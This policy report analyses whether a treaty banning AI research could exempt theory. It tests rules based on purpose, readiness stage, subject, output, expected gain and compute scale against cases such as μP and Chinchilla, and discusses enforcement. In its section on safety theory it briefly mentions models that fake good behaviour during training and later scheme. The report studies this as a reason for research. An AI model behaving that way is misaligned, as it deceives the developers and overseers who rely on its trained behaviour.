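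A reviewer who refused full publication might also find no workable compromise. In December 2011 the US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that Fouchier's study appear only without crucial details, but reversed that advice in March 2012. In CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, board member Michael Imperiale said a major reason was the lack of a practical way to share the full results with selected people. Fouchier had also announced his first results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before officials stepped in. The rule for Adam would be even harder to contain, because a speaker can explain it in one sentence.

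### Stage

NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how far a space technology had progressed. In the version that European research programmes use, level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 2 they have formulated a concept, at level 3 they have experimental proof of it, and at level 4 they have validated the technology in a laboratory. The higher levels cover tests in realistic conditions, prototypes and finally a system proven in operation.

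The European Commission uses the scale to help decide what counts as basic scientific research. Results from research at levels 1 and 2 generally qualify. Levels 3 and 4 require case-by-case decisions, and anything above level 4 does not qualify. The Commission adds a second criterion, industry funding, because research that a company pays for is more likely to end in a product, though it accepts that companies sometimes fund fundamental research without conditions. Neither criterion is decisive. The research organisation applies them through its own screening procedure and consults the national authority where appropriate.

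For a spacecraft engine, moving through these levels takes years of building parts, testing them and assembling prototypes, most of which an inspector can see. A theorem about neural networks can be put into practice with almost none of that work. An engineer can type the main part of μP's rule for Adam as one line of code and test it on a small model the same day. In November 2020, the proof of Yang and Hu's theorem alone was at level 1, but their paper also proposed μP, a concept, which belongs at level 2. The paper's small test of learning rates could count as an experimental proof of concept, which is level 3. By March 2022, after the GPT-3 experiment, the method was well above level 4.

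Readiness levels record how much development people have already done, but for a law meant to prevent development, how much remains matters more. A new engine concept at level 2 may need a decade of expensive work, but the step from the 2020 theorem to the rule for Adam took about a page of algebra. An exemption for levels 1 and 2 would therefore leave officials almost no time between a result they had to permit and one they wanted to stop.

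It is also unclear whether officials should rate the research or the technology it concerns. Hayou's proof is new knowledge about basic principles, which suggests level 1, but it concerns a method that engineers were already using on large models, which suggests level 9. The Commission's wording favours the lower rating, because it refers to the research that produced the result. This protects an honest theorist, since later uses of her work would not change its rating. If officials instead rated the technology as it stands today, Yang and Hu's theorem would have risen from level 2 to level 9 without any further work on the theorem.

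Safety research would lose its exemption as it moved closer to practical use. A paper that derives a property of λ, the quantity singular learning theory uses to compare solutions, is at level 1 or 2. A tool that uses λ to detect new abilities in a small model is at level 3 or 4. If the tool then worked on large commercial models, where it would be most useful, the research would no longer be exempt.

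A laboratory could get around a stage test by dividing a project between two teams. The theorists would publish a derivation at level 2, which would pass the test. The engineers would add the line of code privately and might never write a paper about it. Inspectors could look for the engineers' test runs, but these could be far too small to need approval under MIRI's draft, as the trials in the GPT-3 search were.

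The stage of work leaves better evidence than the researcher's purpose. Officials can examine code, experiment logs and the sizes of trained models. Many European researchers already know the scale from funding programmes. The test also separates *Tensor Programs IV* from *Tensor Programs V*, which the openness test can't do. It would work best for ideas that need large, expensive experiments before anybody can use them, such as a new architecture whose benefits appear only at scale.

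A version for AI would need levels based on what a reader could do with the result. For example, an exemption could end once a paper contains even a few lines of settings that an engineer can copy. *Tensor Programs IV* would then lose its exemption because it lists the exponents of μP for plain gradient descent. A theorist could publish the theorem without the exponents, but a capable reader could work them out. To cover such papers, officials would have to estimate how much work that would take, which means judging the paper's content rather than its stage.

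### Requiring all three

Negotiators could also exempt only work that passes every test. Laboratories could then no longer exempt engineering work just by publishing it, or private projects just by calling them theory. *Tensor Programs V* and the Chinchilla study would fail. Work on singular learning theory for safety would also fail, unless the agreement made safety a permitted purpose.

A rule based on purpose, openness or stage of work would probably still allow both *Tensor Programs IV* and Hayou's proof. In both cases, theorists asked a question about very wide networks, published the answer and had no product to sell with it. Yet only *Tensor Programs IV* changed how engineers tune large models, because Yang and Hu proposed a new way to scale a network, while Hayou explained one that engineers already had.

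## Can a rule go by the content or effect of the work?

Officials would have to look at the work itself to separate *Tensor Programs IV* from Hayou's proof. They could ask what a paper is about, what it gives the reader, how much compute it will probably save, or how large its experiments were. American law already restricts nuclear secrets by subject, and American policy on dangerous biology has judged research by its probable effects.

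### Subject: the nuclear precedent

The US Atomic Energy Act controls information by topic. It calls the controlled information "Restricted Data", which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves this category only when the government declassifies it.

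Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes such information as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person works for a private company and no official has seen it. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for their Article VIII, though they add that nobody has settled whether applying it to private work is constitutional.

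Senator Brien McMahon's December 1945 draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have restricted "related technical information" but not "basic scientific information". Legislators found the line between the two hard to draw, and the Act they passed in August 1946 controlled both.

Scientists then had to decide what to release. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had asked the physicist Richard Tolman and six colleagues, including Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed papers under the system, described their three classes in *Physics Today* in 1950:

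| Class | The committee's advice | Theory it contained | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Release at once | Elementary chain-reactor theory | Chemistry of fission products, medical research |
| II | Release when international events allow | Theories of weapon efficiency, theory of the plants that made bomb material | Nuclear properties of certain critical isotopes |
| III | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war recedes | None among Manley's examples | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures |

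The committee sorted theory by subject. A bomb's efficiency is the share of its nuclear material that splits before the bomb blows itself apart, so a more efficient bomb needs less material for the same explosion. A more efficient training method likewise needs less compute for the same performance. The nuclear theory most like μP was therefore in the class the committee held back.

For a time, the government restricted theoretical papers more tightly than chemistry papers. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from Groves, let laboratory directors release papers in certain fields without central review. The list of fields largely followed Class I, but it left out theoretical work on fission, weapons and reactors, apparently even when the work revealed nothing forbidden. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* has a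 heading for mathematics, so the government had also kept some of it secret.

By 1950 the Commission held that basic science should be free unless it related directly to weapons. Quist reports a later Department of Energy statement that the government had declassified all basic nuclear science by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. The United States and Britain released their research on controlled fusion in 1957. Theory that bore directly on weapon design stayed secret. A version of the Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* that predates the revision in the Federal Register (2018) told officials to presume that mathematics and theoretical physics were unclassified unless other criteria showed otherwise.

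### Would a subject test work for AI?

A similar rule for AI might restrict all research on how to train general-purpose neural networks. It would cover *Tensor Programs IV* from the day Yang and Hu wrote it, without anyone having to predict its uses. It would also cover Hayou's proof and much of singular learning theory, because both are about training. If negotiators added a presumption that mathematics is unrestricted, they would exempt all three.

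The nuclear authorities could safely release basic theory because a reader still had no uranium. Chain-reactor theory did not reduce the amount of material a bomb needs, and the government controlled the material separately. Under a research ban, chips would take the place of uranium, but μP's exponents help a developer get more from the chips it already has.

Secrecy about a basic fact can sometimes work. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement showed that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist thinks that the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But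 the secrecy mattered only because the Germans did not discover their mistake. An engineer who derives the wrong exponent for μP can discover the error within minutes by training a few small models of different widths.

Wartime officials dealt with such cases when they decided what to include in the Smyth Report, the government's official account of the bomb project, published in August 1945. One ground for including a fact was that about 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. For Tolman's committee, too, it counted in favour of release that outsiders could easily obtain the information "by theory or minor experimentation". The rule for Adam easily meets this standard once the theorem is public. Officials who followed the 1945 reasoning would have either released the rule or withheld the theorem as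 well.

Manley noted in 1950 that a reader can sometimes reach a secret through a series of steps, none of which seems worth classifying on its own. He asked how many of the steps belong in a "buffer area" around the secret, and reported that the answer depended on whom you asked. For μP, the buffer would have to include the theorem, the earlier papers on calculating infinite-width limits, and perhaps the tangent kernel.

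### Output: theorems free, recipes restricted

Officials could instead ignore the topic and look at what a paper contains. Researchers would be free to publish theorems and explanations, but not training code, tuned settings or scaling recipes. This rule seems easier to apply, because an official needs only the paper. But the same result about Adam can take each of these forms:

- **Theorem:** as the width n goes to infinity, one training step changes a hidden unit's sum by a finite, non-zero amount only if the learning rate is proportional to 1/n.
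- **Explanation:** every weight moves in the direction that matches its input, so the n effects add up instead of cancelling.
- **Recipe:** when you double the width, halve the learning rate of the hidden layers.

Anyone who understands the theorem can write down the recipe. A theorist could try to hide it by publishing only Yang and Hu's general formula for r, the exponent for how fast feature learning disappears with width, but the reader would then set r to zero and solve for each layer's scaling. An output test would stop the least capable readers from using μP, but those readers are unlikely to be training dangerous models.

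A ban on tuned settings would hardly affect μTransfer either, because each developer finds its own settings on a small model and needs only the exponents from the literature.

The Chinchilla study is different because its value lies partly in its fitted constants. If DeepMind had published only that the exponents for model size and data are about equal, other developers would have learned to increase both at the same rate, but they would have had to run their own experiments to learn that they should use about 20 tokens per weight. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the study's experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, although a rival who wanted only a rough answer could have used far less. A rule against publishing the constants would have had to cover graphs as well as numbers, since Besiroglu and colleagues later read the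 study's data off a published figure.

Restricting code makes the most difference when the idea is simple and the programming is hard. Barnett lists 36 innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, nine of which needed almost no training compute to develop. Most of these nine are ways to divide the same calculation among many chips. An engineer who reads about such a method without the code may need months to write it, whereas μP takes only a few lines.

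The rule could also catch harmless papers. Hayou has to state the μP recipe to prove something about it, and he gives a formula for the best learning rate of a simplified network. Officials could avoid this by exempting any recipe that was already public when the agreement began.

### Expected effect: the biological precedent

Biologists have worked under a rule based on what an experiment will probably produce. The White House issued the US Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential in May 2024. It covers work on certain pathogens and toxins that is "reasonably anticipated" to have one of a list of outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The researcher makes the first assessment and her institution reviews it. Research in the most dangerous category also needs review by the federal department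 that funds it. The policy is tied to federal funding, so a scientist who breaks it mainly risks losing that funding.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House's science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. His order defines this as research that seeks or achieves certain harmful outcomes. The 2024 policy's phrase, "reasonably anticipated", requires a forecast, while "seeks" requires a judgement of purpose and "achieves" can be applied only in hindsight. Under the "achieves" test, Yang and Hu's theorem would have become restricted only once somebody had used it. A replacement policy may use different wording again, so the AI version below follows the 2024 policy.

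Such a version could restrict research if a competent reviewer would reasonably expect it to produce a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 or more in training a general-purpose model with 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold of 1.5 is illustrative, and the next table applies it to a gain of 1.1, which saves about 10% of the compute, and to a gain of 2. The losses in the table come from the corrected Chinchilla formula.

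| | Gain of 1.1 | Gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match an old run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Equivalent progress, at a factor of 3 a year | 1 month | 7.6 months |
| Loss of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, originally 1.960 | 1.957 | 1.943 |
| Result under the threshold | Allowed | Restricted |

This is more precise than the word "dramatically" in Article VIII, and unlike the book's treaty it leaves small improvements alone.

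### Why the size of a gain is hard to use

Reviewers would have to estimate the gain before anyone had measured it. Suppose that in November 2020 a reviewer had given Yang and Hu's theorem a 5% chance of leading to a twofold gain. A rule based on the most likely result would have allowed it, because that result was no gain. But you would expect one in 20 such papers to produce a twofold gain, and a rule that restricted them all would stop 19 harmless papers for each one that produced the gain. A threshold for the size of the gain therefore needs a second threshold for its probability, which reviewers have little evidence to estimate.

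Biological policy makes it easier to forecast the effects of research by limiting the forecast to named pathogens and specific outcomes. A virologist who tries to make a flu virus airborne can say fairly clearly what might happen. Theorists who studied what an infinitely wide network can learn had no comparable list to check.

Even a measured gain depends on the size of the model. Apple's separately tuned settings gave a gain of a factor of 2.3 on a model with 50 million weights, but only about 1.3 on one with 1.3 billion. A threshold of 1.5 would restrict them if they were tested on the small model and allow them if they were tested on the large one. The Transformer's gain, by contrast, grew with compute. The rule therefore has to specify a scale. The version above uses 10²⁴ FLOP, but that is the upper limit in MIRI's draft, so few people could legally run a test at that scale, and reviewers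 would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

The differences in loss are also small. A 1.1-fold gain lowers the loss by 0.0024, or about 0.1%. An official could easily confuse that with the effect of slightly better data or a better learning rate. A twofold gain lowers the loss by about 0.9%, which is easier to detect if both models use the same text.

Small gains also accumulate. Ten improvements with gains of 1.1 each would all be legal under a threshold of 1.5, but together they can reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If their gains multiplied fully, about 12 a year would sustain the threefold yearly progress that the agreement exists to stop. Improvements often overlap, so it would probably take more than 12, but a field with thousands of researchers could produce them. A laboratory could also split up a large improvement on purpose, for example by publishing a twofold gain as eight papers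 with gains of about 1.09 each.

An agreement could instead limit the field's total gain, for example to a factor of 1.2 a year. Two gains of 1.1 would use up that allowance, since 1.1² is 1.21. A third researcher's paper would then be prohibited because two others had finished first. Researchers would hurry to report small gains early in the year. Officials would also miss any improvements that companies kept secret.

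### Experiment scale

Officials can measure compute more easily than they can predict gains. Under a scale test, they would allow any theory whose experiments stayed below a set amount of compute, as most theorists' would, and restrict or review larger projects.

Barnett's catalogue gives an idea of how much such a limit would stop. He looked up the paper behind each of the 36 innovations and added up the compute that its experiments took. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The table applies several limits to his figures:

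| Limit on a project's total compute | Innovations below the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12 of 36 | AdamW, byte-pair encoding |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 | Transformer, SwiGLU, rotary encoding |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 | Grouped-query attention |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 of 36 | Chinchilla scaling laws, multi-token prediction |

The Transformer produced the largest known gain of any change to language models, but its designers' experiments used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla study used more than 2,000 times as much compute for a gain of about 2. A compute limit low enough to stop the Transformer would have stopped two-thirds of the list but still allowed work like *Tensor Programs IV*.

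Barnett counts only published experiments, so he leaves out later tests on bigger models and failed attempts, which could have used far more compute. His list covers pre-training in two families of open models. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so his figures aren't the minimum an innovation requires. He also finds that among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the typical project in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap would slow research more than it would have in the past. This is less reassuring about theory, because a proof needs no experiments.

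The limit would be hard to enforce. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a project achieves 40% of that speed, 16 chips could complete the μTransfer search for GPT-3 in about a day and a half. They could train the final model in about three weeks, though that run was just above the draft's limit for unapproved training.

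### The five cases under all four tests

Whether a test bans something wrongly depends on what it should ban. The table takes the aim of a research ban as given, so it assumes the ban should stop *Tensor Programs V* and the Chinchilla study, which reduced the compute developers need, and should allow safety work and Hayou's proof. It also counts *Tensor Programs IV* as work the ban should have stopped, because that paper's exponents led to μTransfer, although someone who values the theorem for its own sake would disagree.

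| Work | Subject: training general-purpose networks | Output: code, settings or recipes | Effect: anticipated gain of at least 1.5 | Scale: experiments above 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs IV* | Rightly banned | Wrongly allowed if the authors leave out the exponents | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed |
| *Tensor Programs V* | Rightly banned | Rightly banned | Probably rightly banned | Rightly banned, but wrongly allowed with small experiments only |
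| Hayou's proof | Wrongly banned | Wrongly banned, unless public recipes are exempt | Rightly allowed | Rightly allowed |
| Chinchilla study | Rightly banned | Rightly banned | Wrongly allowed as a proposal, rightly banned once the results are in | Rightly banned |
| Singular learning theory for safety | Wrongly banned | Rightly allowed, if tools for inspecting networks are exempt | Rightly allowed | Rightly allowed on small models, wrongly banned on large ones |

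Only the subject test reliably stops *Tensor Programs IV*, but it also bans both pieces of work that a ban should leave alone. The effect test wrongly bans nothing here, but it depends on forecasts that reviewers would often get wrong. In the Chinchilla study, for example, the researchers set out to remeasure the best model size, and few reviewers would have expected the answer to halve the compute a model needs.

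### Combining the tests

Officials would avoid some of these mistakes by combining the tests. A promising combination would leave proofs unrestricted and require review of any new prescription for training at scale, meaning a statement that lets an engineer choose, without further research, a setting, a design or a data mix for a run above, say, 10²² FLOP. The reviewer would then assess how large a gain the prescription offers. She could do this after the experiments, when results are available, but before publication.

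Under this rule, *Tensor Programs V* and the Chinchilla study would go to a reviewer. Hayou could publish freely because he prescribes nothing new, and so could most researchers in singular learning theory. A mistake by officials would usually delay a researcher by some months, whereas under a ban it could lead to her prosecution.

The scale test would help here too. If every project above 10²¹ FLOP also needed review, DeepMind could not have avoided review by publishing the Chinchilla measurements without the advice on model size. The output test would still cover recipes that took very little compute to find.

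In the nuclear programme, the Atomic Energy Commission used a similar system for outside research from 1952, with four categories. Clearly harmless projects were unclassified. The second category covered projects that might produce secret information but did not set out to, and these could also begin in the open. In the third, the field was not on the open list but officials could declassify the results, and in the fourth the whole field was secret. *Tensor Programs IV* would fit the second category. Yang and Hu could have started without permission, but would have had to stop and ask for it when they found the exponents.

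Reviewing takes a lot of skilled labour. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 nuclear documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. At that rate, 10,000 AI papers a year would need 1,000 qualified reviewers, many of whom would be theorists. The Commission reduced the burden by letting laboratories clear routine papers, which is how it handled 60% of 1,250 papers in 1949. An AI authority could let universities do the same for proofs, but it would have to trust them to recognise when a proof contains a hidden recipe.

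*Tensor Programs IV* remains a problem. The published version lists the exponents of μP, so it would have gone to review. The reviewer would probably have released it, because it contains no measured saving on a language model. If she had refused, Yang and Hu could have published the theorem alone, which the rule doesn't restrict, and readers could have worked out the rest.

Governments could try to control the use of a method after publication, as MIRI's draft does with its list of approved methods for large runs. Scher also suggests testing models for capability gains that their developers can't explain. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, if a developer hid a twofold gain in compute efficiency, inspectors who knew the training text would find a loss of 1.943 instead of the expected 1.960. Neither check would cover runs below 10²² FLOP, and an engineer could have used μP's exponents in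 such a run on the day the paper appeared.

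## Should theory be exempt from a research ban?

No workable rule reliably separates *Tensor Programs IV* from harmless mathematics, so negotiators could exempt all theory from a research ban and accept that some theorems will make training cheaper. Whether they should depends mostly on how much safety work needs theory and whether officials could enforce a ban on it.

### What safety might need from theory

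Developers judge a model mainly by testing it. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and two models that give the same answers on all of those inputs can behave differently on others. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a model that only imitates good behaviour during training and acts differently once people rely on it. Its loss can be the same as a trustworthy model's, so the developer can't tell from the loss which one she has.

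In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks theorists to predict such failures from the training process. Infinitely many functions fit the same training data, and which one a network learns depends on choices such as the optimiser and the architecture. If theorists could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule leads to harmful behaviour, developers could step in before the harm occurred and before paying for the whole run. The agenda also covers methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees that hold only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium, and it is an open question whether theory can detect that.

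Simon and colleagues see another use for theory in interpretability. Researchers in that field often assume that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and that only a few concepts are active at once. Simon and colleagues want theorists to derive these assumptions from the way networks train, or to show where they fail. If an assumption fails for some model, an inspector who relies on it could miss a dangerous concept without knowing that her method had a gap.

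Hoogland uses the history of steam power to argue for theory. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and physicists worked out thermodynamics over the following decades. He compares today's safety tests and guardrails to the committee's advice, and thinks a deeper theory has to follow. But the valves came before the theory, and thermodynamics explained how to make engines more efficient as well as why boilers burst.

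### Singular learning theory

Several researchers now apply singular learning theory to neural networks, mainly for safety reasons. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and revises it as data arrive. The learner gives the most probability to solutions with a low value of nL + λ ln n, which balances the loss L on n examples against the solution's complexity λ. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, one for each weight, λ is 5. If two of the ten weights can vary without affecting the loss, only eight squares remain and λ is 4. Suppose the loss of this simpler solution is 0.01 higher. The two solutions are level when 0.01n = ln n, at about 650 examples. With fewer examples, the learner gives more probability to the simpler solution, and with more it switches abruptly to the more accurate one. Theorists call this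 switch a phase transition.

What a large network has learned might change in jumps while its loss falls smoothly, and a developer who watched only the loss would miss them. In the 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan asked Murfet whether such jumps happen outside the theory. Murfet described experiments on language models with about three million weights, which went through four or five stages during training. The models had learned different things at each stage, but the stages were mostly invisible in the loss.

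The result is real, but those models were about 2,000 times smaller than the GPT-3 model that Microsoft and OpenAI tuned with μTransfer. Murfet said it remained unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models. No theorem shows that gradient descent goes through the same stages as a Bayesian learner, which leaves a gap in the argument. Hoogland accepts this gap and treats the Bayesian theory as a source of predictions to test.

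Murfet's larger aim is to find out which learned patterns a model would keep if its circumstances changed. Developers make models behave well by adding or changing training data. Murfet worries that the patterns behind reasoning and planning become more deeply embedded than those behind good behaviour, so the good behaviour would break first. He hopes that quantities related to λ could measure how robust each pattern is, but calls this a motivating story without much support so far.

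### When could a halt end?

Banning theory might also make the halt itself longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models how a pause reduces danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard after a pause of length v is

w · e^(−mv)

where w is the hazard at the start and m is the rate at which safety research adds protection. If m is zero, the pause only delays the danger. If m is 0.5 a year, the hazard takes 4.6 years to fall to a tenth, and if a ban on theory halved m, it would take 9.2 years. In one of the paper's own cases, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the developer's lead allows only 12. Nobody has measured how much of m comes from theory.

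Governments would also need a way to decide when the halt has achieved its purpose. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He then graded several conditions for relaxing a cap on compute. The table below gives his grades, and the last column, added for this report, shows whether each condition depends on theory.

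| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy in tracking the real risk | Ease of verifying | Depends on theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | No |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | High | No |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Not directly |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Partly |

Preparedness means both safety research and society's ability to cope with stronger AI. Finke rates only this condition as highly accurate. One version of it would require a mathematical proof that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Another would require a capable model whose outputs people can fully explain using concepts they understand. Theory would probably help meet both requirements.

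A third version relies on testing. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. A government that had ended its halt after the first round would have made a mistake, which is an argument for understanding why a system is safe.

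Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If theory were illegal for those five years, the organisation would have to write the conditions with roughly today's understanding. However, he assumes a cap on compute, not a research ban, and notes that many developers treat provable safety as out of reach. Governments could also end a halt on a fixed date or after an expert vote, and neither strictly requires new theory.

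### The cost of policing mathematics

Deep learning theorists share most of their tools with other fields. Kernel regression and Gaussian processes are ordinary statistics, and physicists studied large random matrices to understand atomic nuclei long before anyone used them for neural networks. If a ban covered theory, officials would have to decide when a theorem about random matrices counts as AI research. Cautious university lawyers would probably tell mathematicians to avoid even permitted work near that boundary, and the resulting loss of research would go unmeasured.

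Enforcing a ban on theory would also intrude more on private life than enforcing restrictions on chips, because the evidence of theoretical work is in notebooks, conversations and messages. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people are likely to matter for frontier AI research, but the ban would affect many mathematicians and physicists outside that group. He warns that governments could misuse verification methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

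People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will think the harm from restricting theory is small by comparison, and governments already restrict some knowledge about weapons. But restrictions are harder to justify for theory than for engineering, because most theoretical papers save no compute. Officials would have to monitor many harmless researchers to find the few whose results do.

### The same insight serves both ends

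Filan raised the main objection with Murfet, which is that a better theory of deep learning would be generally useful, so it might help people build dangerous systems as much as it helps others prevent the danger. If a theorist found a short explanation of how a network performs some task, an engineer might use it to build a network that performs the task with less computation.

The overlap appears in the safety agendas themselves. UK AISI asks about scheming, but also why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others and what determines the exponents of scaling laws. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems for the field. One is how to define a network's features precisely, which would help interpretability. Others include whether theorists can eliminate every hyperparameter and what makes a good optimiser.

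Hoogland says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". For example, developers improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it when a program confirms its answers to math problems. They use much the same algorithm to make a model more helpful and less harmful, but base the rewards on people's preferences.

A defender of theory can reply that capability researchers can use trial and error in place of theory, while safety researchers often can't. An engineer who lacks a formula for the learning rate can try several values and keep the best. But nobody can safely test whether a model would deceive people in a situation that has never arisen. This is a good reason to think theory matters more for safety, but it doesn't reduce the capability gains that theory produces.

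An exemption would also change who does theory. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Many of the people who stopped would look for related legal work, and theory would be an obvious choice. They would know which results engineers need. Theory has produced only modest savings so far, in a field with many academics, but it may therefore produce more as the only legal kind of AI research. Some laboratories would also relabel their engineering as theory, but theory would speed up even if researchers moved into it honestly.

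### Murfet's conditional argument

Murfet's reply to Filan was that the danger of theory depends on what limits capabilities. Suppose that current methods can't reach human-level reasoning without some new insight into architectures or training. A good theory of how networks learn could then supply the insight, and theorists would have removed the last obstacle to dangerous AI. But if developers can get there by continuing with what they already do, theory adds little to the danger. Filan pointed out that the same question arises for alignment. Together the two questions give four situations:

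| | Capabilities advance without new theory | Capabilities are stuck for want of insight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment advances without new theory** | Theory matters little; compare how much it speeds up each | Theory is mostly a danger |
| **Alignment is stuck for want of insight** | Theory is mostly a benefit | Theory could free both; compare how much it speeds up each |

In 2024 Murfet leaned towards the bottom left. He thought that capabilities had needed essentially no theory, because large networks are in some sense easy to get working. He thought alignment had not gained much from experiments and might be a different kind of problem. He also thought it would be embarrassing for humanity to face disaster and then learn that a small number of people could have prevented it with a few years of hard thought.

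He said he would reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau that theory seemed likely to break, or if experimental work at large companies began to solve the central problems of alignment. He also said his estimate was uncertain, because one theoretical result can suddenly explain many things, and a judgement that looks sensible today might look foolish in six months.

### What a cap on compute does to the argument

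Murfet was describing a world in which developers could make up for weak methods with more compute. A compute cap takes that option away, so developers deliberately move capabilities towards the right-hand side of the table.

Under a cap alone, developers might not need new theory to make AI more capable, since they could still improve their data, fit learning rates to small runs and try new architectures. A research ban would prohibit those methods too. If the ban exempted theory, that would be the main legal way left to make AI more capable. Leaving theory unrestricted is therefore riskier under both a cap and a ban than under a cap alone.

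One measure of the added risk is how much sooner a capability arrives. If other progress divides the compute needed for a capability by r each year, a single theoretical advance that divides it by g brings the capability forward by ln g / ln r years. The table uses g = 2, the largest saving anyone has claimed for μP or Muon.

| Progress from all other sources | How far a twofold saving brings a capability forward |
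|---|---|
| 3× a year, roughly the older estimate | 7.6 months |
| 2× every 13 months, Forethought's figure for fixed compute | 13 months |
| 1.1× a year, as an example of a ban that works well | 7.3 years |

The better the ban works, the more time each exempt theorem costs.

A cap also affects alignment, though. Safety researchers could still experiment with existing models, but they couldn't train larger ones to see whether their methods still work, so they would depend more on theory to predict how larger models behave. A halt would also give slow mathematical work years that it lacks while companies are racing. A cap therefore moves the world towards the bottom right of the table, where the outcome depends on how much theory speeds up each side. If a ban held other progress to 1.1× a year, a theory that halved the compute needed would have to let safety work finish more than seven years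 sooner to be worth it. At 3× a year, eight months would be enough. There is some evidence on how much compute theory saves, but almost none on how much time it saves in alignment.

### What could inspectors see?

A theorist may need no chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposed treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work when checking compliance. His later catalogue of 28 mechanisms is mostly about chips, companies and secret data centres, but a few could apply to theory.

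| Mechanism | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A project that a colleague or student knows to be illegal | A theorist who works alone |
| Interviews with researchers | Contradictory accounts, or known experts who have gone quiet | People nobody thought to interview, and uses the theorist hasn't foreseen |
| Review before publication | The full result, before other people read it | Results that the author keeps secret or posts anonymously |
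| Review of training code on monitored chips | A new method when somebody first uses it there | The theorem itself, and any use on hidden chips |

Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Fines on individual mathematicians would be too small for a share to tempt many people, so governments would have to offer fixed rewards. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone working on a state project.

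Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at a site. Interviews would be less useful for theory because, while a chemist knows whether she has made a nerve agent, theorists may not know what their results make possible. In November 2020, Yang and Hu could not have told an inspector whether their work let GPT-3 be tuned with less compute, since nobody had tried. Interviews would work better for detecting whether a known group had continued its work in secret.

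Review before publication suits theory best, because most theorists want to publish. Scher would require it only of organisations and researchers that the authorities have listed as high-risk. That list probably wouldn't include a mathematician at a small university who becomes interested in wide networks. If governments required review of everyone, they would be reviewing much of applied mathematics.

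Most people obey the law, so a ban can have a large effect even if officials rarely detect violations. But academics who study theory for safety would mostly stop, while a secret government laboratory could carry on with a few mathematicians and no large data centre. A ban on theory would therefore be more certain to end its safety benefit than to remove its danger.

### Checking methods when somebody uses them

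Governments could let theorists work freely but control what developers do with the results. Scher regards this as one of the most valuable mechanisms. Anyone training a model on a large monitored cluster would submit the code, and reviewers would check that every method in it was either known before the agreement or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could do most of the reviewing, which would protect commercial secrets. Someone who developed a new method on a small hidden cluster would still want a large one for the final training run, and would have to reveal the method to use it.

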